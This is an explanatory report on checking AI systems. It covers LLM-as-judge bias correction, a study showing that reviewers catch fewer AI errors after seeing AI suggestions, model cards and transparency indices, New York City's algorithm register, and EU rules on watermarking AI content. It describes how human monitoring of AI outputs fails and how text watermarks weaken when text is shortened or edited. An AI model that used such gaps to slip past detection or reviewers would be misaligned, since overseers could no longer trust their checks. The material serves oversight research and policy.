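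In Arawjo's simulations, false findings from numerical scores were most common when agreement was high. A judge with little random error but a steady bias produces a difference that looks precise and real. Arawjo therefore advises applying the correction however high the agreement is, and tuning the judge on separate data. If the bank adjusts its prompt until the judge matches the reviewers on the 1,000 sampled answers, those answers will understate the judge's errors on the other 99,000.

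Arawjo also suggests at least 30 human labels for each version or group in a comparison, though the bank would need many more for a rare fault.

### When the correction fails

The method depends on a random sample. Suppose reviewers read only the answers that the judge flagged, because those are already in their queue. They would overrule one in eight, so the correction would be −12.5 points and the estimated fault rate would be −4.5%, which is impossible. Other biases are harder to notice. If reviewers skip long conversations and the chatbot makes most of its mistakes there, the estimate will be too low, and the margin of error will not reflect this.

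The correction also depends on reliable human labels. If reviewers recognised only 80 of the 100 faults in the sample, they would report a fault rate of 8%, the same as the judge's. The correction would then be zero, and a judge that underestimates the fault rate would appear unbiased.

Experts disagree about the right label for some answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators usually combine several people's ratings into a single "gold" label. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how this can hide disagreement. Three trained examiners marked Thai bar-exam essays, and where the marking rules gave no guidance, they split between two coherent readings. Most of the 26 AI judges followed the majority reading. An organisation that chose its judge by agreement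 with the panel would have adopted that reading without deciding to. If the bank's terms are ambiguous, it should settle what they mean before anyone labels a sample.

A correction applies only to the judge and the outputs used to calculate it. If a new version of the judge flags 11% of the same answers and the bank still adds 2 points, it will report 13% when the true rate is 10%. Changing the chatbot can cause the same problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare two models on biology questions. Both judges were far better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. With a related correction method, reusing one model's human labels for both could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model. The bank therefore needs a new sample whenever the judge, its prompt or the chatbot changes.

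### What people catch after they see the AI's answer

The reviewers in the bank's sample don't see the judge's verdicts, but reviewers who handle referred cases normally do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied how AI help changes which mistakes people catch. Researchers from Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley, led the work, with co-authors at Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions.

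The researchers assembled 3,957 questions with known answers from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI model and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They left out datasets that AI models already answered almost perfectly, since people could add little. In July and August 2026, 416 people recruited online made 35,613 judgements. The researchers counted the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

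Some participants worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled these answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from simply accepting its top answer. In a third condition, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks and filled in answers that people could edit.

| | Working alone | With answers from Sonnet | With tasks from Gemini |
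|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Sonnet alone got about 1,370 questions wrong. People working alone answered about 500 of these correctly, while people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions answered only about 280 correctly. Those who saw the suggestions did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would not have noticed that its reviewers were catching far fewer of the AI's errors. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

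Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of people who chose from the list found the right one in a lie-detection dataset, and 16% did in an emotional-intelligence dataset. Gemini often left people little to do, because on one dataset it had already filled in 96% of the smaller tasks.

This evidence has limits. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study and could not confirm that they had assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The participants were also online workers, not trained reviewers. But the drop was large and appeared with both kinds of help, so the AI's influence is the most likely explanation.

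The unaided answers contained useful information. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, and always knowing whether to trust Sonnet or the people would have raised this to 78.0%. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's (φ = 0.41) than the two models' errors did with each other (φ = 0.60). Nobody yet has a reliable way to use this advantage. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, and even with the best selection rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

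Shi and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence but not its verdict, so some kinds of AI help may be compatible with independent judgement. In another field, checking whether social science results can be reproduced, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports in its title that people did no better with AI help than without it.

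The same influence could spoil the bank's statistical correction. Suppose its reviewers see the judge's verdicts on the sample, and this reduces the number of the judge's errors they correct by the same proportion as in the Sonnet comparison. They would find about 17 of the 30 missed faults and six of the ten false alarms. The estimate would become less accurate, falling from 10% to 9.1%, but it would look more precise, because the judge and the reviewers would disagree less often and the margin of error would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.9.

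### Which outputs reach a reviewer

In many systems, people see only the outputs the model is uncertain about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much this selection depends on technical settings. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared the results with labels from human coders. The model was classifying text, not judging another AI, but the rule for referring cases to people works the same way in both tasks.

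Yorke ran the task in eight configurations that a public body might reasonably choose, including one that gave the model no examples and another that asked it to reason step by step. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different topics in different configurations. For 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same topic and the human coders gave a different one. A rule that sent questions to a person only when the configurations gave different topics would have sent none of these.

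Yorke then applied a referral rule that flagged any output with a confidence score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For the bank's 100,000 answers, that would be between 900 and 41,000 referrals.

| Configuration | Share flagged | Accuracy on all outputs | Accuracy on unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

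In the default configuration, the rule sent many of the errors to a reviewer. With step-by-step reasoning it was almost useless, because nearly every score was close to 1, including those for wrong answers. The experiment shows that a technical setting can keep almost everything away from reviewers even when an organisation has a written policy of human review. It doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because the high scores may be partly due to the software, which took the score from a single point in the model's output that could come before the final answer. Yorke did not test how well people would have handled the flagged cases.

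Repeating the default configuration five times gave different topics for 5.4% of the questions. Yorke used a general model name that didn't fix the version, a common practice that also makes it hard to tell when a judge has changed.

Yorke also examined 37 UK and EU policy documents. They generally call for testing and human oversight, but do not consistently call for organisations to report how their settings affect which cases people review. An auditor could ask for the share of outputs the system refers to people and the error rate in a random sample of the rest.

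### Reviewing safety arguments

AI judges can also review assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety or security. Developers of cars and medical devices use them to persuade regulators. The case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of such long cases may comment on the presentation and neglect the argument.

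Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tried to automate part of this work. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 produced the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. All four models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the kinds of mistake they made. Some comments were invented, and others were too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

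They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. These measures indicate whether a review would help its reader, but not how many serious flaws it missed. A coherent review that overlooks a missing test result could do more harm than a vague one, because a regulator might rely on it. A stronger test would be to plant known flaws in assurance cases, such as a claim backed by evidence about an older version of the system, and count how many the AI and the human reviewers each find.

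### Weighing coverage against independence

The case for AI judges rests largely on coverage and cost. Norman and colleagues list prices in April 2026 of between $0.15 and $5 per million tokens, the pieces of words that models read. If the bank's judge reads 1,000 tokens for each answer, checking 100,000 answers costs between $15 and $500, plus a little for the verdicts. *LexRubric* reports a cost of about $1.50 for each answer an expert scored. At that rate, expert review would cost $150,000 for all the answers and $1,500 for a sample of 1,000. A judge is also consistent in that it doesn't get tired. But its mistakes are consistent too, and a bias that affects every answer can do more damage than the scattered errors of several reviewers.

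The argument against showing reviewers an AI judge's verdict is that they may stop giving the independent opinion that makes them worth adding. The study by Shi and colleagues is the best evidence of this. Although it lacked random assignment, it is strong enough that an organisation that shows its reviewers the verdict should have to demonstrate that they still catch the AI's errors.

The bank can use the judge to find most of the faulty answers and a separate group of reviewers, who never see the verdicts, to check a sample for faults that the judge misses. When money is short, managers are most likely to cut the separate sample. Reviewing the 8,000 flagged answers would cost $12,000 at the same rate and lead to about 7,000 corrections, while the $1,500 sample turns up only 30 faults that the judge missed. But without those 30, the bank would have no reason to suspect that 3,000 faulty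 answers had reached its customers undetected.

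## Model documentation and public registers of AI systems

Anyone who checks an AI system needs to know what it is for, which version is running and what data its developer trained it on. Most of this information comes from the developer's own documents. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model may read there that the developer removed postcodes from the training data, and so decide not to test whether the model penalises certain neighbourhoods.

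### From datasheets to system cards

Makers of electronic parts publish datasheets that list each part's operating limits. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the creators explain how and why they collected the data and which uses they advise against. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that each describe one model. They wanted developers to report accuracy separately for groups such as women and men, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

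People rarely use a model on its own. A chatbot combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and sometimes tools such as web search, so companies began to write system cards that cover the whole product. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Companies now use system cards to report tests for dangerous capabilities and describe their safeguards.

### Formats that software can read

Software can't easily compare a thousand model cards if every author chooses different headings. Programmers solved a similar problem with the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its bills of materials for every program that contains that component. With such a list for AI models, the company could find every model trained on a dataset that turned out to contain private medical records.

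Two widely used formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how a working group added AI and dataset profiles to SPDX 3.0, released on 16 April 2024. CycloneDX has included a machine-learning bill of materials since 2023. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, describes only datasets.

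The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a model documentation form, which is separate from the Annex IV documentation for high-risk systems. The form specifies who may receive each item. Companies that build products on a model routinely get some of the information, while authorities have to request theirs. The public has no right to see the completed form.

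| Document or format | Main fields | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, recommended uses, upkeep | Creators of the dataset |
| Model card | Intended use, training and test data, results by group, limits | Developer of the model |
| System card | Risk tests, safeguards, known failures of the whole product | Company that releases it |
| SPDX 3.0, AI profile | Version, licence, model type, training data and settings, resource use, limits, safety risk | Developer or supplier |
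| SPDX 3.0, Dataset profile | Origin, size, preprocessing, intended use, known biases, sensitive data | Creators or supplier of the dataset |
| CycloneDX machine-learning bill of materials | Task, architecture, datasets, performance, intended users, technical and ethical limits | Developer or supplier |
| Croissant | Licence, files and their checksums, columns and data types, training and test portions | Publisher of the dataset, often with software that reads the files |
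| EU model documentation form | Architecture, size, distribution, permitted uses, training process, origin of data, computing power, energy | Provider of the model |

A complete record can still contain little information. The SPDX field for sensitive personal data accepts "yes", "no" or "noAssertion", and a developer who chooses "noAssertion" has filled it in without answering the question. The formats also have gaps. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with a list of evidence that a security team would want, and found that neither explicitly covers some items, such as the rules a company follows when it loads a model file. Those rules matter because some types of model file can run hidden code.

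### A false record that passes every format check

Suppose the developer of the credit-scoring model removed postcodes from the training data for version 2.0 and recorded this correctly. For version 2.1, an engineer retrained the model on an older file that still contained postcodes. A colleague copied the old record, changed the version number and the date, and signed it with the company's digital key. It now reads:

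| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1 |
| Release date | 2026-09-14 |
| Training data | Loan applications 2015–2024, postcodes removed |
| Known limits | Not tested on business loans |

The entry on training data is false, but software that checks the record will find nothing wrong with it.

| Property | What it means | Layer that can test it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Every required field has an entry | Automated check | Pass |
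| Well-formed | Each entry has the right format, such as a valid date | Automated check | Pass |
| Signed | The holder of the company's key signed the record, and nobody has changed it since | Automated check | Pass |
| True | The entries describe the actual model | Audit or test of the model | Fail |

The signature makes it hard for the company to deny that it made the statement, which would help the bank in a dispute. It is not evidence that anyone checked the statement before signing.

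An auditor with access to the company's systems could compare the checksum in the training log with that of the cleaned file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If the two differ, the company used some other file. The company could have its training software write the checksum into the record automatically, so that nobody could copy an old one by mistake. Someone would still have to open the file to confirm that it contained no postcodes.

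An outside auditor without this access could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode. If the score changes, the model uses postcodes and the entry is almost certainly false. If no score changes, the entry may still be false, because the model could have been trained on postcodes and learned to give them no weight. An AI judge that compared the record with the company's older documents would probably miss the error, since those documents describe version 2.0 and match the record.

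One false entry can also weaken several other checks. The bank copies it into its assessment of the model's effect on fundamental rights, its auditor skips the postcode test, and its loan officers tell applicants that their address doesn't affect the score. They may all be careful, but they are all wrong together because they relied on the same record.

### How complete model cards are

The largest study of model cards uses data from before the current generation of AI. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by October 2022. Of these models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

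| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures measure only whether a section was present. Even in popular models' cards, a limitations section might do little more than protect the developer legally. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of these sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was "not intended for production".

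About 85% of the sections on environmental impact matched the templates of two automated tools for building models. Environmental impact was also one of only two sections that became more common over time, although it started from almost nothing. This suggests that developers are more likely to document something if software does it for them.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect a model's popularity. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. Developers may therefore have a commercial reason to write a card, but the experiment did not test whether the cards helped users choose a suitable model.

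More recent evidence suggests that technical details are now common but other information is still scarce. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Only about 60% mentioned uses for which the model was unsuitable, and about 20% covered how to interpret its decisions. The sample was small and the method different, so these figures don't show how much cards have improved since 2022. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable models with publicly downloadable weights came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

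### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about the large models on which other products are built. For the third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. A company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, which covered the resources used to build its main model, the model itself, and how people use it.

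Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then let the companies respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
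| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall in the average from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates how much companies cut back, because the researchers made the test harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, often with facts they had never published before. Mistral, which lost 37 points, did not submit one in 2025.

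But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta submitted a report in both years and its score still fell 29 points, though the new indicators may explain part of that.

The most useful results for an auditor are about evidence that outsiders can test. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four published risk evaluations when they released their models, and only IBM made its risk evaluations repeatable. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and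 architecture.

Like the study of model cards, the index measures disclosure. The researchers did not test the models to check whether the companies' statements were true. A company can even earn a point by saying it lacks a figure and naming who has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used.

For the six companies that did not submit reports, Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for the same information as the human researchers. For each company, the agent missed information that the researchers had found on an average of eight indicators, and found information they had missed on an average of 13. The researchers did better when the task required close reading of long technical documents, while the agent did better when the facts were scattered over many pages. The two searches worked well in parallel because they tended to miss different things.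 Experts still had to check the agent's findings because some looked relevant but weren't.

### New York City's register of algorithmic tools

A public register lists the systems an organisation uses, so people can learn that a system exists before they ask how well it works. New York is one of a few cities that publish exactly which algorithms their agencies use, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The city's Local Law 35 requires this disclosure and is separate from Local Law 144, which covers employers' hiring tools.

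A New York City agency must report a tool if it uses AI or a similar method of data analysis, helps to make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. The latest register, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 2025 and lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Another 39 agencies took part and reported none. The city also publishes the register as a machine-readable dataset.

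One entry describes a model that the child-welfare agency has used since 2018. The agency has about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them an extra quality review, so it uses the model to pick those in which a child seems most likely to suffer severe harm. The entry describes the training data, the output and how staff use it. It also notes that reviewers and investigators don't see the scores, which should help them judge each case independently. But it gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell how many children at serious risk were among the roughly 47,000 cases the model did not select.

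Finding tools that agencies have not reported is harder. At a City Council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard, an official from the technology office, said that agencies had achieved 100% compliance for four years, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). A second transcript, citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), shows that this figure relies on self-certification. Agencies decide which tools to report and certify that they have complied, and Foard said of the technology office, "we accept that certification."

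Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked Foard why the Department of Buildings had reported no tools. The Forum noted that a 2023 state audit had found the department let inspectors use AI to look for defects in building facades without requiring them to report it. Foard said the decision was up to the department, but agreed to follow up. The department reported no tools for 2025 either. This may be correct if the inspectors' tools don't meet the legal definition, but the register doesn't show whether they do.

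### The state's audit in August 2026

On 27 August 2026 the State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published a follow-up to that 2023 audit. The original audit covered AI governance from January 2019 to November 2022 at a sample of city agencies, including the police, schools, child welfare and buildings departments. For the follow-up, auditors checked whether the technology office had carried out the original's three recommendations: to adopt a unified AI framework, identify policy gaps, and put effective governance policies in place. The office had only partly implemented each one by April 2026, according to Smart Cities Dive.

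The auditors found that the city had made some progress by developing definitions of AI, publishing preliminary guidance on generative AI, convening a steering committee and beginning to design a process for assessing risks. But City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools, consistent citywide standards and a formal process for public concerns. Risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The technology office had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

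In its reply, the technology office said that it was reviewing the recommendations and that the March register contained a record number of tools. That does not answer the finding about the inventory, because the number could have risen either because agencies started using more AI or because they reported tools they had left out before. The register could help to separate these explanations, since each entry records when the agency first used the tool. If a tool first appears in the 2025 register but has been in use since 2021, an auditor should ask why it was missing from the earlier ones.

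To estimate how many tools are still missing, an auditor could compile a second list without using the register, for example from purchasing records and staff interviews. Suppose this list has 40 qualifying tools and 20 of them are also among the 86 in the register. The register then contains about half of the tools that the auditor found. If it contains half of all tools, the city has about:

86 × 40 ÷ 20 = 172 tools

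This method, which biologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two lists miss tools independently. If both lists tend to include expensive, well-known systems and miss free software that a single office has downloaded, the true number will be higher than 172.

The City Council has required the administration to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, which could do this work. The office will analyse agencies' tools, assess their risks and set up a process for complaints. When City & State reported on the audit, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further.

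Even a complete register would omit important information. At the time of the 2024 hearing, agencies did not have to disclose what they had paid for a tool, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024). It took a full audit, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, to conclude that the technology office had poorly managed MyCity, a city services project that had cost $100 million.

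### Whether documents help later audits

Critics say that documentation requirements reward form-filling, and there is evidence for this. Companies that prepared their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the companies' effort. Earlier editions of the index gave credit for statements as vague as saying that a language model can do "text generation". A company with a large compliance team can do well on such an index without making its model any safer.

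But asking for documents can also bring out useful facts. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

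A document's value to an auditor depends on whether its statements can be proved wrong. An auditor with access to the model and the data can test the statement "Version 2.1 approved women at 93% of the rate for men on our 2025 test data", but has no way to disprove "We take fairness seriously". The false entry about postcodes was useful because it gave an auditor a specific claim to test.

Regulators could therefore ask for fewer statements and have an auditor test a sample of them. The auditor should choose some of the statements in the sample for their importance. If a company's records contain 5,000 factual statements, a random sample of 300 would have only a 6% chance of including the one about postcodes.

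## Marking AI-generated content in the EU

Model documents and registers describe whole systems, so people can't use them to check whether a particular picture is AI-generated. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks on the content itself. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but Article 50 already applies.

Suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of floodwater around a real hospital for a climate change campaign. The agency posts it on a social network, where people crop, save and reshare it. Some viewers will want to know whether the flood happened.

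### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(2) applies to the provider, which here is the company behind the image generator. The company must add machine-readable marks to the images, audio, video and text its system produces, and make these outputs detectable as AI-generated. Its methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

Article 50(4) requires the deployer, here the agency, to tell people when a picture, recording or video is a deep fake, meaning AI-generated or altered content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The hospital picture meets this definition. For satire, fiction and other evidently creative work, a discreet notice is enough. AI-generated text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Even then, it needs no label if it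 has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers. A resident who made the same hospital picture as a joke would have no duty under Article 50 to label it, although the generator's provider would still have to ensure it was marked.

| Date | What began to apply |
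|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling by deployers, and marking by systems new to the EU market |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Deadline for companies that signed the code of practice to make their watermark detectors work together |

The law firm Steptoe explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI gave older systems four extra months, but only for the marking duty. Providers that still don't mark their output now risk fines, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the high-risk duties.

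### The layers in the code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how to mark AI-generated content, which Article 50 doesn't specify. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply, while others have to persuade national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

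The code is based on the view that, in most cases, "no single marking technique suffices". It therefore requires at least two machine-readable layers for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. A provider can use a single technique instead if it proves that that technique works at least as well.

One required layer is signed metadata. The image generator attaches a timestamped note to the file stating that AI made the picture, and signs it with the provider's private key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check the signature. The code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC, a technical standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA meets the description. C2PA is an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and its signed notes are known as Content Credentials. Some cameras and photo-editing programs also use them.

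The other required layer is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. The watermark remains when someone copies the image without its metadata. Free-form text, such as a chat message, can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. The code also accepts a single layer for AI in a closed product that can't export its output.

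Under the code, providers may use fingerprints or logs in addition to the required layers, but not as a substitute for them. A fingerprint is a short description of an image or sound that software can match even after alterations, while a log stores the output word for word. Both require the provider to keep a record of what people have generated, which creates a privacy risk.

Providers must offer a detector for each marking technique they use, because the marks can't be checked without one. Detectors must generally be free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its costs are substantial. Authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups get unlimited free access. The result must show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or something else, and users can download a signed copy. Providers may also offer forensic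 detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, but the code describes this as not mature enough to rely on.

The last layer is a visible label from the deployer. The agency can use a free EU icon with the letters "AI", or its own equivalent, and must place it where people notice it without clicking. In a video, the label must appear at the start and again after interruptions. An audio-only deep fake needs a spoken warning or a recognisable sound.

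For text, human review can replace this label. Publishers that rely on the exemption must name the person with editorial responsibility and describe how they organise reviews, though media companies can use their existing procedures. But the code expressly exempts publishers from documenting each review. If an AI-written article appears without a label, an authority can check that the publisher has a review policy but may be unable to tell whether anyone reviewed that article. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness when employers publish no audit.

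### What changed between the drafts

The code went through drafts in December 2025 and March 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) compares them with the final text.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | Several, without specifics | At least two, with exceptions |
| Watermark that the public can read | Required for images, audio and video | One of several ways to make detectors work together |
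| Fingerprints and logs | Required where necessary | Optional |
| Types of label | Common scheme that separated fully AI-generated from AI-assisted content | No common scheme, but more detailed rules on design and placement |
| Detectors that work together | Weaker duty | Required by 2 February 2027 |

The change to the public watermark probably matters most to ordinary viewers. With a mark that anyone could read, a person looking at the hospital picture wouldn't have needed to know which company's detector to try. According to IPTC, fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to each provider's system in turn. The February deadline should reduce this work. Providers can meet it by adopting a common method for sending queries, building a shared detector, adding a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use, or choosing another solution that works equally well.

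### Detecting a text watermark

A language model writes one token at a time and often has several suitable tokens to choose from. A text watermark uses those choices to leave a pattern. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple version, the green-list method, in 2023.

Before the model picks each token, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves, and makes the tokens in one half, called "green", slightly more likely. The division changes from token to token, so a reader sees no pattern. A detector with the key can recreate every division and count the green tokens in the text.

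In unmarked text, about half of the tokens will be green by chance. The detector measures how far the count is above that:

z = (green tokens − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

T is the number of tokens, and √(T/4) is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unwatermarked text. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Only about 1 in 75,000 unwatermarked texts would score that high. With the same 65% share in 50 tokens, z is only 2.1, which about 1 in 56 unwatermarked texts would reach.

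With a z-score threshold of 4.2, a school that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would probably accuse nobody wrongly. With a threshold of 2.1, it would wrongly accuse about 180 students. At a green share of 65%, a text needs about 180 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, which is why the code exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. According to the code, this limit is expected to fall as methods improve.

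Editing has a similar effect to shortening the text, because the tokens a writer substitutes will be green only about half the time.

| Text | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 (65%) | 4.2 |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 65% | 2.1 |
| 200 tokens, half replaced | 115 (57.5%) | 2.1 |
| 800 tokens, half replaced | 460 (57.5%) | 4.2 |

The calculation treats tokens as separate coin tosses, so a careful detector counts a repeated phrase only once.

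Claude uses a different method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes it as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Even without a watermark, Claude would use a random number to choose between two equally good words. The watermark derives that number from a key and the preceding words, so it doesn't favour one half of the vocabulary. A detector with the key checks whether the words fit the numbers derived this way. When Google DeepMind used the technique on part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot, users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses did not differ significantly.

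Both methods need a long text with real choices between words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Facts and computer code leave fewer choices than an essay does. A factual passage with a green share of only 57% would need more than 800 tokens to reach a z of 4. The 200-token limit is therefore optimistic for many common uses of chatbots, and the code allows for less reliable detection in shorter texts.

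### What a mark shows

If the hospital picture carries a valid signature from the image generator, the generator almost certainly processed that file and nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show whether the hospital flooded. Someone can also post a genuine, camera-signed photograph of a 2019 flood with a caption claiming that it happened yesterday. As with the signed model record that gave the wrong training data, the signature identifies who made a statement but doesn't confirm that it is true. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the same distinction for text watermarks.

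A mark doesn't establish authorship either. A translation by Claude carries a watermark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. Proofreading is less clear. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a proofread text may trigger the detector, but Anthropic later said that a few corrections may leave too little to detect. Detection depends on how much Claude rewrites. A teacher who finds a mark therefore has reason to ask how a student used Claude, but no proof that Claude wrote the essay.

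A missing mark proves even less than a detected one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists innocent reasons why the company's detector may find nothing: the text may be too short or heavily edited, the file may have lost its metadata, or the content may predate the model's support for marking. The detector also can't recognise text from another company's model, because that model uses a different key.

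Suppose 500 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and detectors find marks on 300 of those, or 60%. Of the 700 pictures with no detected mark, 200 are AI-generated. A viewer who assumed that all 700 were real photographs would be wrong about 29% of them.

### How the layers survive ordinary use

Metadata is the most fragile layer. Anthropic notes that a file can lose it when someone takes a screenshot, changes the format or saves the file again. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Someone who screenshots the hospital picture to send to a friend creates a new file without the generator's signature.

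Image watermarks last longer. In 2023 Pierre Fernandez and colleagues tested Stable Signature, a watermark for image generators, on pictures cropped to a tenth of their area. Their detector identified more than 90% of the cropped pictures, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. Google DeepMind designed its SynthID image watermark to survive filters, colour changes and the compression that websites commonly apply. Both accounts come from the methods' developers, and a picture that has gone through several apps may have more than one kind of damage.

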